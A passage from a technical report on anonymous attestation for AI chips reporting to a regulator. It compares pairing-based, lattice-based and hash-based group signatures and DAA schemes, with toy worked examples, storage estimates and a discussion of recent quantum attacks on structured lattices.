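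A cruder way to erase a secret stored in fuses is to blow all the fuses that are still intact, since a fuse can change only once, from intact to blown. Storing eight yearly secrets of 256 bits each would take 2,048 fuses, while storing 416 weekly ones would take more than 100,000. The manufacturer would have to leave the fuse-blowing circuit working after the chip left the factory, and show that nobody could later tell which fuses were blown to store the secret and which were blown to erase it.

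Erasing once, at retirement, is easier than erasing every week. The erase command would have to remove f, the credential and any stored random seeds. If the issuer generated f, it would have to delete its copy too. But a chip without a credential can't produce reports, so erasure would lower the resale price if the buyer needs them, and owners would then have a reason to skip it.

A separate identity key would help. The chip would never sign anonymous reports with this key, so the key could stay in fuses permanently. The chip would use it to join a group and, after erasing its old secret f, to sign a confirmation of the erasure. It could then choose a new f and join again for the next owner. The seller would still have to trust the manufacturer's firmware to erase the secret, because a signed confirmation can't prove that no copy survives.

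An owner can't run the erase command on a chip that has been stolen or no longer starts. The owner can physically destroy a broken chip, but a stolen one keeps whatever secrets it held when it was taken. If it signed daily reports with one permanent f, a theft at the end of week 300 exposes 2,100 of them. Yearly secrets reduce this to at most 366 reports, and weekly secrets reduce it to seven.

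## Can lattice-based group signatures replace pairing-based ones?

Lattice-based group signatures can already do the same job as the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme without relying on discrete logarithms. If their security assumptions hold, they would keep an archive anonymous even against a quantum computer. But the signatures are fifty to several hundred times longer, no standard covers them, and their speed on a processor as small as a root of trust is largely unknown.

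### Two problems about small numbers

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Designers usually work with two related problems, both of which involve finding small whole numbers.

In the short integer solution problem (SIS), the attacker receives a modulus q and a table A of random numbers, and must find a list z of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that every entry of A·z is divisible by q. Suppose q is 101 and A has a single row, (17, 44, 23). It is easy to find a solution with large numbers, such as (44, −17, 0), which works because 17 × 44 − 44 × 17 = 0. Finding one with small numbers, such as (2, 1, 1), which works because 34 + 44 + 23 = 101, takes some searching. Real tables have a thousand or more rows, and the same list of small numbers has to work for all of them.

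In the learning with errors problem (LWE), the attacker sees a table M and the numbers M·x + e, where x is secret and e is a list of small errors. The tracing tag in the previous section was an example with the secret x = (7, 30), the modulus 101 and a table with rows (12, 5), (40, 9) and (3, 77). Without errors, anyone could solve the first two equations to get x. With the errors 1, −1 and 2, the published numbers are (33, 44, 10), and the same two equations give (31, 13), which is far from x. The third row shows that this answer is wrong, because 3 × 31 + 77 × 13 is 84 modulo 101, which is not close to 10.

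An attacker could try all 10,201 possible secrets in the toy system, but real secrets contain a thousand or more numbers. In the formal version of the problem, as Tran and colleagues state it, the attacker only has to tell the published numbers from random ones. If that is hard, finding x is hard too.

Compact schemes replace each number in the tables with a polynomial, often one with 128 coefficients. A polynomial of that size represents a 128 × 128 block of numbers. The polynomial versions of the underlying problems are called Module-SIS and Module-LWE. The space saving comes from extra structure in the lattice, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

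### From a chip's identity to a signed report

Most lattice group signatures follow a 2003 design by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi. The issuer signs each chip's identity number. When the chip signs a report, it encrypts that number under the opening authority's key and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the encrypted number. *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications* (Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon, 2022) presents a compact version.

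**The issuer signs the identity.** The issuer publishes two tables, A and B, and a target u. Chip number i receives a list s of small numbers that satisfies

[A | B + i·G]·s = u (modulo q),

where the bar means that the tables stand side by side. G is a fixed table of place values, such as 1 and 10, which lets the issuer write any number using small digits. The issuer can find s because it built B as A·R, where R is a secret table of small numbers.

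For example, take q = 101, A = (17, 44), G = (1, 10) and u = 60. If R has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), then B = A·R = (−27, 61), which is the same as (74, 61). For chip 3, B + 3·G is (77, 91). The issuer finds s as follows:

1. It picks a small random list, say (1, 0). Multiplying A by this list gives 17, so it still needs 43 to reach 60.
2. It divides 43 by 3 modulo 101, which gives 48, because 3 × 48 = 144 leaves 43.
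3. It writes 48 as 8 ones and 4 tens. The last two numbers in s are therefore 8 and 4.
4. It subtracts R·(8, 4) = (12, −4) from (1, 0), which gives the first two numbers, −11 and 4.

The chip's credential is (−11, 4, 8, 4). Anyone can check it, since 17 × (−11) + 44 × 4 + 77 × 8 + 91 × 4 = 969, which leaves a remainder of 60. At real sizes, making a credential for a new identity without R would require solving Module-SIS. The real scheme also chooses each credential at random from a bell-shaped distribution, so that a collection of credentials does not reveal R.

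**The chip encrypts the identity.** The opening authority's public key is an LWE instance, which in the toy system consists of the table M and the numbers (33, 44, 10). The opening key is (7, 30). To encrypt a 1, the chip picks some rows of M at random, say the first and third, and adds them to get (15, 82). It then adds the matching public numbers, 33 and 10, plus 50, about half of 101. The report contains (15, 82) and the total, 93.

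The authority computes 15 × 7 + 82 × 30 = 2,565, which leaves 40, and subtracts this from 93 to get 53. Since 53 is close to 50, the chip encrypted a 1. If it had encrypted a 0, it would have left out the 50 and the authority would have got 3, which is the sum of the two errors. In the real scheme, one polynomial carries all the bits of the identity, and the ciphertext is about a kilobyte.

The chip commits to its identity, its credential and the randomness it used to encrypt that identity. It then proves that the credential is valid for this identity, that the ciphertext contains the same identity, and that the secret numbers are small. It includes the report in a hash used by the proof, which makes the proof a signature on the report.

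The chip must prove that the numbers in its credential are small, because anyone can find a credential made of large numbers. This is the most demanding part of the proof. In a pairing-based proof, the chip hides its secret by adding a random number of any size. A lattice scheme needs small random numbers, so the result can reveal information about the secret. Suppose the secret is a number from −3 to 3, and the chip adds a random number from −10 to 10. A result of 13 would reveal that the secret is 3. The chip therefore discards any result outside the range from −7 to 7 and starts again. Each of the 15 remaining results is equally likely for every possible secret, so the published number reveals nothing about it.

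This is called rejection sampling. Real schemes apply it to thousands of numbers at once, using bell-shaped distributions. *Shorter Lattice-Based Group Signatures via “Almost Free” Encryption and Other Optimizations* (Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses parameters that require about 27 attempts per signature on average.

The 2022 scheme proves the exact Euclidean length of a secret list of numbers by treating them as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the coefficients are 2, 1 and −3, multiplying the polynomial by the same polynomial in 1/X gives a constant term of 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, the square of the list's length. The chip proves that this term is correct, using random values to hide the other terms.

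The 2021 scheme proves only a looser statement, which involves a multiplier that the opening authority has to guess to open a report. This takes fewer than two guesses on average if the chip followed the protocol. But someone who uses a lot of computing time to prepare a malicious report may be able to force the authority to use a similar amount to open it. An owner with a violation to hide could exploit this. The 2022 scheme removes the problem, so it is the better choice for a regulator.

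### What keeps the chip anonymous

In the 2021 scheme, anonymity depends on the hardness of Module-LWE. Lyubashevsky and colleagues show that an attacker's advantage against anonymity is at most twice the advantage achievable against Module-LWE, plus a negligible amount. Traceability, meaning that nobody can produce a report that opens to an innocent chip or to no chip, depends mainly on the hardness of Module-SIS.

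The two problems are linked. If someone finds small whole-number multipliers that combine the rows of an LWE table to zero, applying them to the published numbers cancels the secret and leaves only a sum of small errors. Random numbers would rarely give such a small result, so they could usually tell the published numbers from random ones. A big enough advance against SIS would therefore threaten anonymity too.

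The attacker in the anonymity game knows every chip's signing key, so extracting a retired chip's credential does not help anyone find its old reports. However, as in the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham proof, the attacker can't ask for signatures to be opened. Lyubashevsky and Nguyen's *BLOOM* estimates that protecting another lattice scheme against such requests would increase its signature size from about 20 kilobytes to 30. The chip would encrypt its identity under two keys and prove that both ciphertexts contain the same value.

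Lattice commitments in current schemes hide their contents only computationally. In both the 2021 and 2022 schemes, the proof that the commitments reveal nothing assumes that Module-LWE is hard. This guarantee is weaker than the unconditional hiding of the pairing-based proof.

To save space, the 2021 scheme uses the same numbers as both commitment and ciphertext. One part of the commitment is A0·r, where A0 is a public table and r is a short random list. Another part is b·r + i, where b is public and i is the chip's identity. An attacker who can find r from the first part can subtract b·r from the second and read the identity without an opening key.

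For a large archive, though, attacking the opening authority's public key would be more efficient. In the 2021 scheme this key consists of two LWE instances, and an attacker who solves both can open every report, just as the authority can. Switching to lattices therefore keeps the weakness of the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme, where finding two logarithms is enough to open everything, but replaces the logarithms with a problem that has no known fast solution, even with a quantum computer.

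A group signature loses little by giving up unconditional hiding, since its encrypted identity could not be hidden unconditionally anyway. Replacing an untagged BBS credential with a lattice credential built on the 2022 proof system loses much more, because the holder would no longer be hidden unconditionally. Argo, Gueneysu and colleagues have implemented such lattice credentials. A chip maker who switched to one from BBS would gain protection against future forgery, but the anonymity of stored reports would depend on LWE. Designers could make the commitments hide their contents unconditionally by enlarging their random part, but the proofs would be longer.

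### Using lattices only for the encryption

An archive needs anonymity that lasts for decades, but the credential only has to resist forgery until the chip maker replaces it. This suggests a hybrid, such as the group signature in *Better Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Lattice Encryption*, which uses a conventional signature scheme for the credential and lattices to encrypt the identity. The scheme relies on lattice assumptions for privacy but not for resistance to forgery.

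The proof has to show that a conventional commitment and a lattice ciphertext contain the same identity. The commitment must also hide the identity unconditionally, or an attacker with a quantum computer could recover it from the commitment without breaking the ciphertext.

A hybrid would suit an archive well if people trusted its conventional half for the next few years. After the warnings of December 2026, a 256-bit pairing curve is a poor choice for that half. RSA, which the first DAA standard used, is an alternative. A quantum computer would break RSA too, and the chip maker would then have to issue new credentials, but the stored reports would stay anonymous.

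### How large the signatures are

The earliest lattice group signatures were mostly theoretical, with sizes around 50 megabytes. *Floppy-Sized Group Signatures from Lattices* (Boschini, Camenisch and Neven, 2018) reduced this to 910 kilobytes. The table compares that scheme with later ones and with the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham signature on BLS12-381, which is 336 bytes long (three 48-byte points and six 32-byte numbers).

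| Scheme | Signature | Public key | Group size | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh–Boyen–Shacham on BLS12-381 | 336 bytes | Under 1 KB | No effect on size | About 123 bits by older estimates, none against a quantum computer |
| Boschini and colleagues, 2018 | 910 KB | 501 KB | 34 million | – |
| Lyubashevsky and colleagues, 2021 | 203 KB | 96 KB | No effect on size | About 128 bits |
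| Lyubashevsky and colleagues, 2022 | 92 KB | 48 KB | No effect on size | About 128 bits |
| Lyubashevsky and Nguyen | 20 KB | 3.2 KB | 2 million | About 128 bits |

Lyubashevsky and Nguyen's signature is the shortest because it uses a different construction. Each chip number i has a target that anyone can compute by hashing i. The issuer uses its trapdoor to find a short list s_i for which A·s_i equals the target. To sign, the chip proves that it knows a short list for one of the targets, without revealing which. The proof grows from 17 kilobytes for 64 members to only 20 kilobytes for two million.

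However, the signer and the verifier have to process the target of every member. If a million chips report once an hour, the verifier receives about 278 reports a second and has to process 278 million targets a second. The chip maker could reduce this work by dividing the chips into groups of 1,024, which would also shorten the signatures to 18 kilobytes, but each chip would then be anonymous only within its group. For large groups, Lyubashevsky and Nguyen recommend the 2021 and 2022 schemes, whose running times don't depend on the number of members.

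In the most recent proposal, *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited*, Delhom, Fouque and colleagues (2026) depart from the usual approach by trying to minimise the number of values that the zero-knowledge proof has to hide, since such proofs are complex with lattices. The issuer uses its own basis of short vectors to derive a separate one, called a delegated basis, for each member. Such a basis lets its holder find short solutions in a lattice. The paper reports that the scheme is efficient, keeps the security properties of the 2003 definition and relies only on standard lattice assumptions. It is designed for static groups, whose members are fixed at the start.

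The compact schemes in the table rely on the common idealisation that a hash function's outputs are truly random. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoid this idealisation in *Lattice-Based Group Signatures in the Standard Model, Revisited* and still achieve full anonymity from standard SIS and LWE. They also reduce the sizes of earlier schemes of this kind, some of which had extremely large signatures or keys. The idealised schemes remain the realistic choice for a chip.

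### Lattice DAA

Lattice-based DAA needs a replacement for the tag K = B^f, which lets verifiers recognise when a chip reuses a base. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice-Based DAA* (Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, 2019) uses an LWE sample instead. It also lets the chip choose its own secret. The chip sends the issuer a scrambled form of the secret with a proof that it is well formed, and the issuer signs the secret without seeing it. This prevents a dishonest issuer from signing reports in the chip's name, which it could do if it had generated the whole key. The scheme's estimated signature size is roughly 2 megabytes.

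Chen, Hough and El Kassem, in *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, reduced this to 37.7 kilobytes in 2024, for a security level of 128 bits and up to about a trillion chips. The chip's secret has three parts, e1, e2 and e3. To sign, the chip hashes the basename to get a table D, and publishes the pseudonym

nym = D·e1 + e′,

where e′ is a list of small errors computed from e3 and the basename. The same chip therefore always produces the same pseudonym for the same basename. If it used fresh errors each time, someone could compare the results and learn about the secret. With a new basename, the pseudonym looks random to anyone who can't solve LWE.

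The pseudonym is 4.1 kilobytes and the proof is 33.6. The security chip and its host, which in an AI server could be the main processor, make the proof together. The host stores the credential, while the chip keeps e1, e2 and e3, which fit in 0.77 kilobytes. The host can't sign without the chip and doesn't learn the chip's secret.

This design has the same weaknesses in an archive as the DAA schemes it would replace. Anyone who has a chip's e1 can identify that chip's reports by checking whether nym − D·e1 is small. An attacker without the chip can get e1 by solving the LWE problem in one of the chip's pseudonyms, so linking a whole archive takes about one LWE solution per chip.

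The joining records can also identify the chips, as in FIDO's scheme. Each chip joins with a pseudonym made from the issuer's basename, and the issuer keeps a list of these pseudonyms to stop any chip from joining twice. If the list also contains serial numbers, an attacker can test a recovered e1 against each entry. EPID's blinded commitment prevents this test, so directly replacing EPID with this scheme would make the joining records more dangerous.

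Chen and colleagues rely on the standard assumptions and a newer one called ISIS_f, which mainly supports the claim that nobody can forge credentials. If ISIS_f failed, a chip maker would have to stop trusting new reports, but the pseudonyms in old reports would still depend on Module-LWE.

### What a year of reports would take up

One million chips that report every hour produce 8.76 billion reports a year. The signatures alone would take up 1.75 terabytes at 200 bytes each, or 1.75 petabytes at 200 kilobytes each. The table gives the figures for specific schemes.

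| Signature scheme | Size | Signatures from one year |
|---|---|---|
| Boneh–Boyen–Shacham on BLS12-381 | 336 bytes | 2.9 TB |
| Lyubashevsky and Nguyen | 20 KB | 175 TB |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 (DAA) | 37.7 KB | 330 TB |
| Lyubashevsky and colleagues, 2022 | 92 KB | 806 TB |
| Lyubashevsky and colleagues, 2021 | 203 KB | 1,780 TB |
| Boschini and colleagues, 2018 | 910 KB | 7,970 TB |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 (DAA) | About 2 MB | 17,500 TB |

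Storage is a weak reason to stay with pairing-based signatures. If a million AI chips each reported hourly using the 2022 group signature, a year of reports would fill about 41 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which is a modest expense for the owner of that many chips. Reporting daily would reduce the total to two disks. Sending the hourly reports would take an average of about 200 megabits a second across the whole fleet.

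The longer signatures would also do little to discourage someone from harvesting reports, because an attacker who only wants to identify the chips later can throw away the proofs. For the 2022 scheme, the attacker need only keep the encrypted identities, which are about a kilobyte each, and a year of them would fit on one 20-terabyte disk. For the 2024 DAA scheme, a year of pseudonyms and basenames would fit on two such disks.

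### What is missing

Speed is the largest unknown for a chip maker. As far as Argo and colleagues knew, nobody had fully implemented the proof system behind the 2022 group signature until they did so for their credentials. Chen and colleagues have not implemented their DAA scheme, and name this as the next step. They say its running time is hard to assess because today's TPM interfaces are optimised for operations such as elliptic-curve exponentiation. The speed comparison for lattice EPID mentioned earlier is only with another lattice scheme, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a pairing-based one.

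Memory could be a problem too. In the 2024 DAA scheme, two of the public tables used for signing contain 531 polynomials of 512 bytes each, or about 272 kilobytes. A small security processor might not have room for them, although it could recompute them piece by piece from a short seed. Rejection sampling also makes signing time depend on how many attempts fail. An AI accelerator could probably handle this work easily, but the chip secret might then have to leave the root of trust, unless the two divided the work of the proof as in the DAA scheme.

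The older anonymous schemes already have standards, with TPM 2.0 and the international standard ISO/IEC 20008-2 both covering DAA on elliptic curves. The new US post-quantum standards cover ordinary signatures and key exchange, which can replace a chip's identifying certificate but can't make its reports anonymous. Delhom and colleagues wrote in 2026 that group signatures still lacked efficient quantum-safe constructions, so a quantum-safe standard may be some way off.

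Chips are also made over many years, and the best openable schemes have been proven secure only for static groups. The algebra of the 2021 and 2022 schemes does allow an issuer to make a credential for a chip built later, because the public key doesn't depend on the list of members. But the issuer computes each chip's whole signing key, so an owner accused of a violation could claim that the issuer had forged the report. Libert, Ling and colleagues introduced lattice tools that let new members join at any time. *BLOOM* lists several compact schemes that also allow this, but their public keys grow with the group. MatRiCT+, for example, needs about 3 kilobytes per member, or 3 gigabytes for a million chips. The method from the 2019 DAA scheme, in which the issuer signs a secret it can't see, could be adapted to group signatures without making the public key grow with the group.

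Lattice designs for revocation and for limiting the opening authority are mostly separate. Tran and colleagues list schemes with verifier-local revocation and others with message-dependent opening, but a regulator might want both in one compact signature. Splitting the opening key among several holders also requires a much larger ciphertext. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB (2026)* reduces the ciphertext for shared decryption from 540 kilobytes to just under 30, but that is still about thirty times the size of the encrypted identity in the 2022 scheme. A chip would also have to prove that the larger ciphertext contained its identity.

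Weekly opening keys would be easier to add. In the 2021 and 2022 schemes, as in the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme, a chip's credential doesn't depend on the opening authority's key, so the authority could publish a new LWE key every week.

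## What protects the archive if lattice schemes weaken too?

An archive signed with a compact lattice scheme stays anonymous only as long as problems such as Module-LWE stay hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in far fewer steps than cryptographers had thought possible, though only on enormous lattices. It does not threaten any scheme at the sizes used today. But stored reports may need protection for decades, so a chip maker has reason to look for a second safeguard.

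### What Anthropic found

Anthropic made the discovery with unreleased Claude models and sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances.

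CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm works on module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Each polynomial in these rings has n coefficients, where n is a power of two, and X^n counts as −1. The rank, k, is roughly the number of polynomials in a secret. Ignoring smaller factors, the algorithm takes n^(poly(k)·log n) steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), where the exponent is at most a constant times log n.

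If the constant is c and the logarithm is to base 2, the attack takes 2^(c·(log n)²) steps, which is 2^(64c) for n = 256 and 2^(81c) for n = 512. Doubling the polynomial length therefore raises the exponent by only about a quarter, whereas it would double the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack.

For now, the constants make the algorithm useless. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the US standards. The older attacks need vastly fewer operations, but they are also far out of reach. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these older attacks mostly ignore the algebraic structure.

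An attack that takes more than 2^1000 operations may not stay out of reach permanently. Bringing it down to 2^100 would mean cutting the exponent by about 900, whereas the improved sieve cut it by only about 20 for pairing curves in 2016. In the simplified formula, though, c would only have to fall from about 16 to about 1.6. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson also warns that such constants very often improve. Any attacker would still need a large quantum computer.

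Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, but other research has produced a theoretical one. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, derives a slightly faster attack on structured LWE from a theorem in other recent papers. The attack would beat existing methods only on astronomically large lattices.

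### What this implies for group signatures

Compact lattice group signatures often use polynomials with 128 coefficients, half as many as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An LWE secret of a thousand or more numbers fills at least eight of these polynomials, so the rank is probably eight or higher, compared with two for ML-KEM-512. Both differences should help protect the archive, because the new algorithm gains its advantage as the number of coefficients (n) grows and slows down as the rank (k) grows.

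They do not give a security level. CIRG describes the effect of rank only as "poly(k)", and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much computation the attack would need against a group signature. Ryan notes that the modulus and error size also matter a great deal, and designers of group signatures choose both to suit their zero-knowledge proofs.

The 2019 version of lattice DAA looks more exposed. Chen and colleagues based it on Ring-LWE, Ring-SIS and a related problem called NTRU. A Ring-LWE secret is a single polynomial, so designers strengthen the scheme by making that polynomial longer, which adds little protection against the new algorithm. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep the polynomial length n at 256 and increase the rank, which is the number of polynomials in the secret. A group signature meant to protect an archive should do the same.

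### Removing the structure

Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, and recalls asking in 2022 why the standards did not use them from the start. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and other papers in the same release strengthened their theoretical foundations. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, and it carries more weight because the same research did find a weakness in structured ones.

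Attacks on unstructured lattices have also improved. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps, where n is now the number of entries in the secret and Θ hides a constant factor. The divisor grows extremely slowly, from about 1.9 for a thousand entries to 2.6 for a million. The result also covers only certain combinations of modulus and error size, so it doesn't threaten a well-chosen scheme.

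Removing the structure makes the table larger. A table with 1,024 rows, 1,024 columns and two bytes per number fills 2 megabytes, compared with 16 kilobytes when built from polynomials of 128 coefficients. A chip could regenerate the random table from a short seed instead of storing it. The opening authority could publish 20 lists of 1,024 numbers, or about 40 kilobytes, to receive a 20-bit identity, which is enough for a million chips. The encrypted identity in each report would take about 2 kilobytes, roughly the same as in a compact scheme whose secret also contains 1,024 numbers.

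The zero-knowledge proof is the harder part, because the chip would have to prove a relation involving about a million separate table entries instead of about 8,000. The proof's commitments are also a problem, because in today's compact schemes they hide their contents only as long as Module-LWE is hard. An attacker who could solve Module-LWE could read the identity from a commitment without breaking the unstructured ciphertext.

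### Encrypting the identity under two problems

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. In a chip report, a hybrid would be meant to keep the identity hidden unless both schemes fail.

To protect its identity if lattice schemes weaken, the chip can split it into two random-looking shares and encrypt each with a different scheme. Suppose it is chip 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 101. The chip picks a random number, say 58, and encrypts it with a lattice scheme. It then encrypts 3 − 58, which is 46 modulo 101, with a scheme based on another problem. The opening authority decrypts both shares and adds them to get 104, which is 3 modulo 101. An attacker who breaks only one scheme learns 58 or 46, and either number is equally likely for every chip.

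Encrypting the whole identity separately under each scheme would weaken protection, because breaking either one would reveal it. The double encryption that protects some lattice signatures against attackers who can request openings has the same weakness, so it can't replace splitting.

Using RSA or an elliptic curve as the second problem would help if someone found a way to break lattices with ordinary computers. It would add no protection against Anthropic's algorithm, because a quantum computer large enough to run that algorithm could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. The December disclosures about elliptic curves make them an even weaker choice.

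A better candidate is encryption based on error-correcting codes, in which an attacker has to work out which few bits of a long message someone has flipped. The US standards agency NIST has chosen a code-based scheme, HQC, as its backup for ML-KEM. But HQC is built to deliver a random key between two parties. In a chip report, the chip would also have to prove that the code-based ciphertext contains one share, that the lattice ciphertext contains the other, and that the two add up to the identity in its credential. Codes usually work with single bits and lattice proofs with numbers modulo a large q, so the combined proof would be longer and harder to check than either proof alone.

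Complexity is itself a danger. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to search published designs for mistakes and broke eight of them. All eight failed because of flaws in the construction, while the underlying hard problems remained unbroken. In two encryption variants, the contents could be recovered from a single ciphertext, and a lattice voting protocol no longer protected voters from coercion. A hybrid would survive a mistake in the encryption of one share, but it might not survive a mistake in the proof that connects the shares, because that proof handles both.

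### Every tag needs the same protection

A hybrid ciphertext achieves little if the same report contains a tag whose security depends on one hard problem. Suppose a chip splits its identity between a lattice scheme and a code-based scheme, but adds the DAA tag K = B^f so that verifiers can reject leaked secrets. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can ignore the ciphertexts, recover f from the tag and find all the chip's reports.

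*Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes DAA's fully anonymous signatures from its pseudonymous ones. Choosing the fully anonymous kind would not help, because both kinds contain such a tag in the pairing-based versions.

The chip has to merge a second tag into the first, because publishing them side by side would let an attacker choose which to break. In the earlier lattice example, the secret x = (7, 30) produced the tag (33, 44, 10) modulo 101. The chip could use a cipher and a second, independent secret to compute a mask, say (70, 12, 95), and publish only the sum, (2, 56, 4). An attacker would then have to break the cipher to remove the mask and also solve LWE.

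If both parts depend only on the chip's secrets and the verifier's basename, the chip produces the same tag each time, so the verifier can still recognise it. To reject a chip whose secrets have leaked, verifiers would need both secrets. The chip would also have to prove that it computed the mask correctly, which means running a cipher inside a lattice proof. The revocation values need similar treatment, as do the commitments unless they hide their contents unconditionally.

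### Attestation from ciphers and hash functions

Another option is to build the signatures using only symmetric primitives, such as ciphers and hash functions, which scramble data without relying on lattices or curves. *Sphinx-in-the-Head* (2024) presents a group signature built from them and argues that they are less prone to unknown attacks than newly proposed hard problems. Their lack of algebraic structure makes anonymous signatures difficult to construct, but *Improved Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge with Applications to Post-Quantum Signatures* (2018) had already built group signatures from them by making the underlying proofs shorter.

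For attestation, the main early design is the version of EPID by Boneh, Eskandarian and Fisch, in *Post-Quantum EPID Signatures from Symmetric Primitives*. It uses a keyed function f, such as a cipher, whose output looks random to anyone without the key:

1. To join, the chip receives a challenge c from the group manager and answers with f(sk, c), where sk is its secret. The manager certifies the answer and the challenge together.
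2. To sign a report, the chip picks a random r and publishes r with the tag t = f(sk, r).
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the same sk produced both the tag and a certified answer.
4. It also proves that sk did not produce any tag on the manager's list of revoked signatures.

In ZKB++, one of the candidate proof systems, the chip splits its secret into three shares and simulates three computers that calculate f together, each holding one share. It commits to a record of what each computer did. A hash that the chip cannot control then selects two of the three records, the chip reveals them, and the verifier checks that they agree. Two shares reveal nothing about the secret. A cheating chip can pass one round with probability up to two thirds, so the proof needs 219 rounds to reduce the chance of successful cheating to about 2^−128.

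The first design needed 217 megabytes per signature for a group of about a billion chips, mostly to prove that the manager's signature on the certificate was valid. Boneh and colleagues were able to remove that proof because Intel, as group manager, was already online to check every attestation from its processors' protected environments.

In the revised design, the manager arranges all the credentials in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. The manager signs the root, and anyone can check that signature outside the zero-knowledge proof. The chip only has to prove that its credential belongs to the tree, which takes 20 hashes for a million chips. The table gives the resulting sizes. The last column assumes a stronger attacker, who can evaluate the hash function on a quantum computer.

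| Chips in the group | Signature | Signature with the stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.37 MB | 2.64 MB |
| 1,024 | 1.85 MB | 3.59 MB |
| About 1 million | 3.45 MB | 6.74 MB |
| About 1 billion | 5.05 MB | 9.89 MB |
| About 1 trillion | 6.65 MB | 13.0 MB |

Each doubling of the group adds only 0.16 megabytes in the middle column. These figures are for LowMC, a cipher designed to keep such proofs short, assuming it behaves ideally. A cautious chip maker might prefer AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, and accept longer signatures.

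One million chips reporting hourly would produce about 30 petabytes of signatures a year, roughly 37 times as much as the 2022 lattice group signature would. Daily reports would reduce this to 1.3 petabytes, or 63 disks of 20 terabytes. Boneh and colleagues suggest using the scheme in applications that already transfer a lot of data, such as film streaming. Daily reports from an AI data centre might also be practical.

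The frequent updates also create a privacy problem, because each signature includes the latest root the chip has received. If 50 chips have been offline for ten weeks, a report with a ten-week-old root probably came from one of them. A verifier could prevent this by accepting only the current root, but then the offline chips could not report.

In *Hash-based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the single tree with a modified form of SPHINCS+, a hash-based signature scheme. Their DAA scheme supports up to 2^60 members and minimizes the security chip's share of the work. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) also proposed a hash-based EPID that improves on the design by Boneh and colleagues.

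Replacing the algebra does not stop someone who extracts a chip's secret, sk, from computing f(sk, r) for every r in the archive and finding the chip's reports. They can also compute f(sk, c) for each joining challenge c and match the result to a serial number if the manager kept one. Someone without sk has to search for it, which would take a quantum computer about 2^64 successive trials for a 128-bit secret and 2^128 for a 256-bit one. The longer secret is therefore the better choice for an archive.

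These EPID and DAA designs have no opening authority. A regulator could add one by giving it a copy of every chip's secret. To open a report, the authority would try each secret until one produced the report's tag. With a fast cipher, a million trials would take well under a second. But the authority could also forge reports in any chip's name, and a thief who copied the secrets could open the whole archive.

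### Can an openable report be anonymous unconditionally?

Ciphers can fail too, though that seems less likely than a failure of lattice schemes. Only unconditional anonymity would remove the need to guess which problems will still be hard in 2042, but a simple argument shows that no group signature with a public opening key can provide it.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can run the authority's key-generation program on every possible string of random bits. The attacker keeps any secret key whose public key matches the published one, and uses it to open the archive.

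Even if several secret keys match the same public key, the chips do not stay anonymous. The chips receive only the authority's public key, so their reports cannot depend on which matching secret key the authority holds. An attacker who picks among the matching keys with the same probabilities as the key-generation program will, on average, identify the right chip exactly as often as the authority does. Making the opening procedure unreliable does not help either, because it hinders the authority as much as the attacker.

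The same conclusion follows from full anonymity, which requires that nobody except the authority can tell two chips' signatures apart, even with both signing keys. If someone publishes two chips' signing keys, anyone can send the authority a bit that only the authority can read, by signing with the first key for a 0 and the second for a 1. Every fully anonymous group signature scheme therefore contains a public-key encryption scheme, which unlimited computing power can always break.

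Symmetric primitives suit DAA and EPID better than they suit fully anonymous group signatures, which require strong public-key encryption. Nobody knows how to build such encryption from ciphers and hash functions alone.

The key-search argument makes three assumptions:

- The authority's only advantage over the attacker is its secret key.
- The chips share no other secrets with the authority.
- The attacker has everything that the authority uses to open a report.

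The argument does not apply if there is no opening authority, because there is no opening key to search for. An untagged BBS credential works without an opening authority, but the regulator then cannot trace a violation. The other options keep the authority and change what it knows.

**Sending the opening data separately.** Designers of electronic voting systems similarly want anyone to be able to check the count, without allowing a future computer to reveal how people voted. Some designs publish a perfectly hiding commitment to each vote and send the values that open it to election officials through a private channel. Someone who copied only the public data can never read the votes. The tradeoff is that a sufficiently powerful attacker could make a commitment appear to contain a different vote, but only before the count was over.

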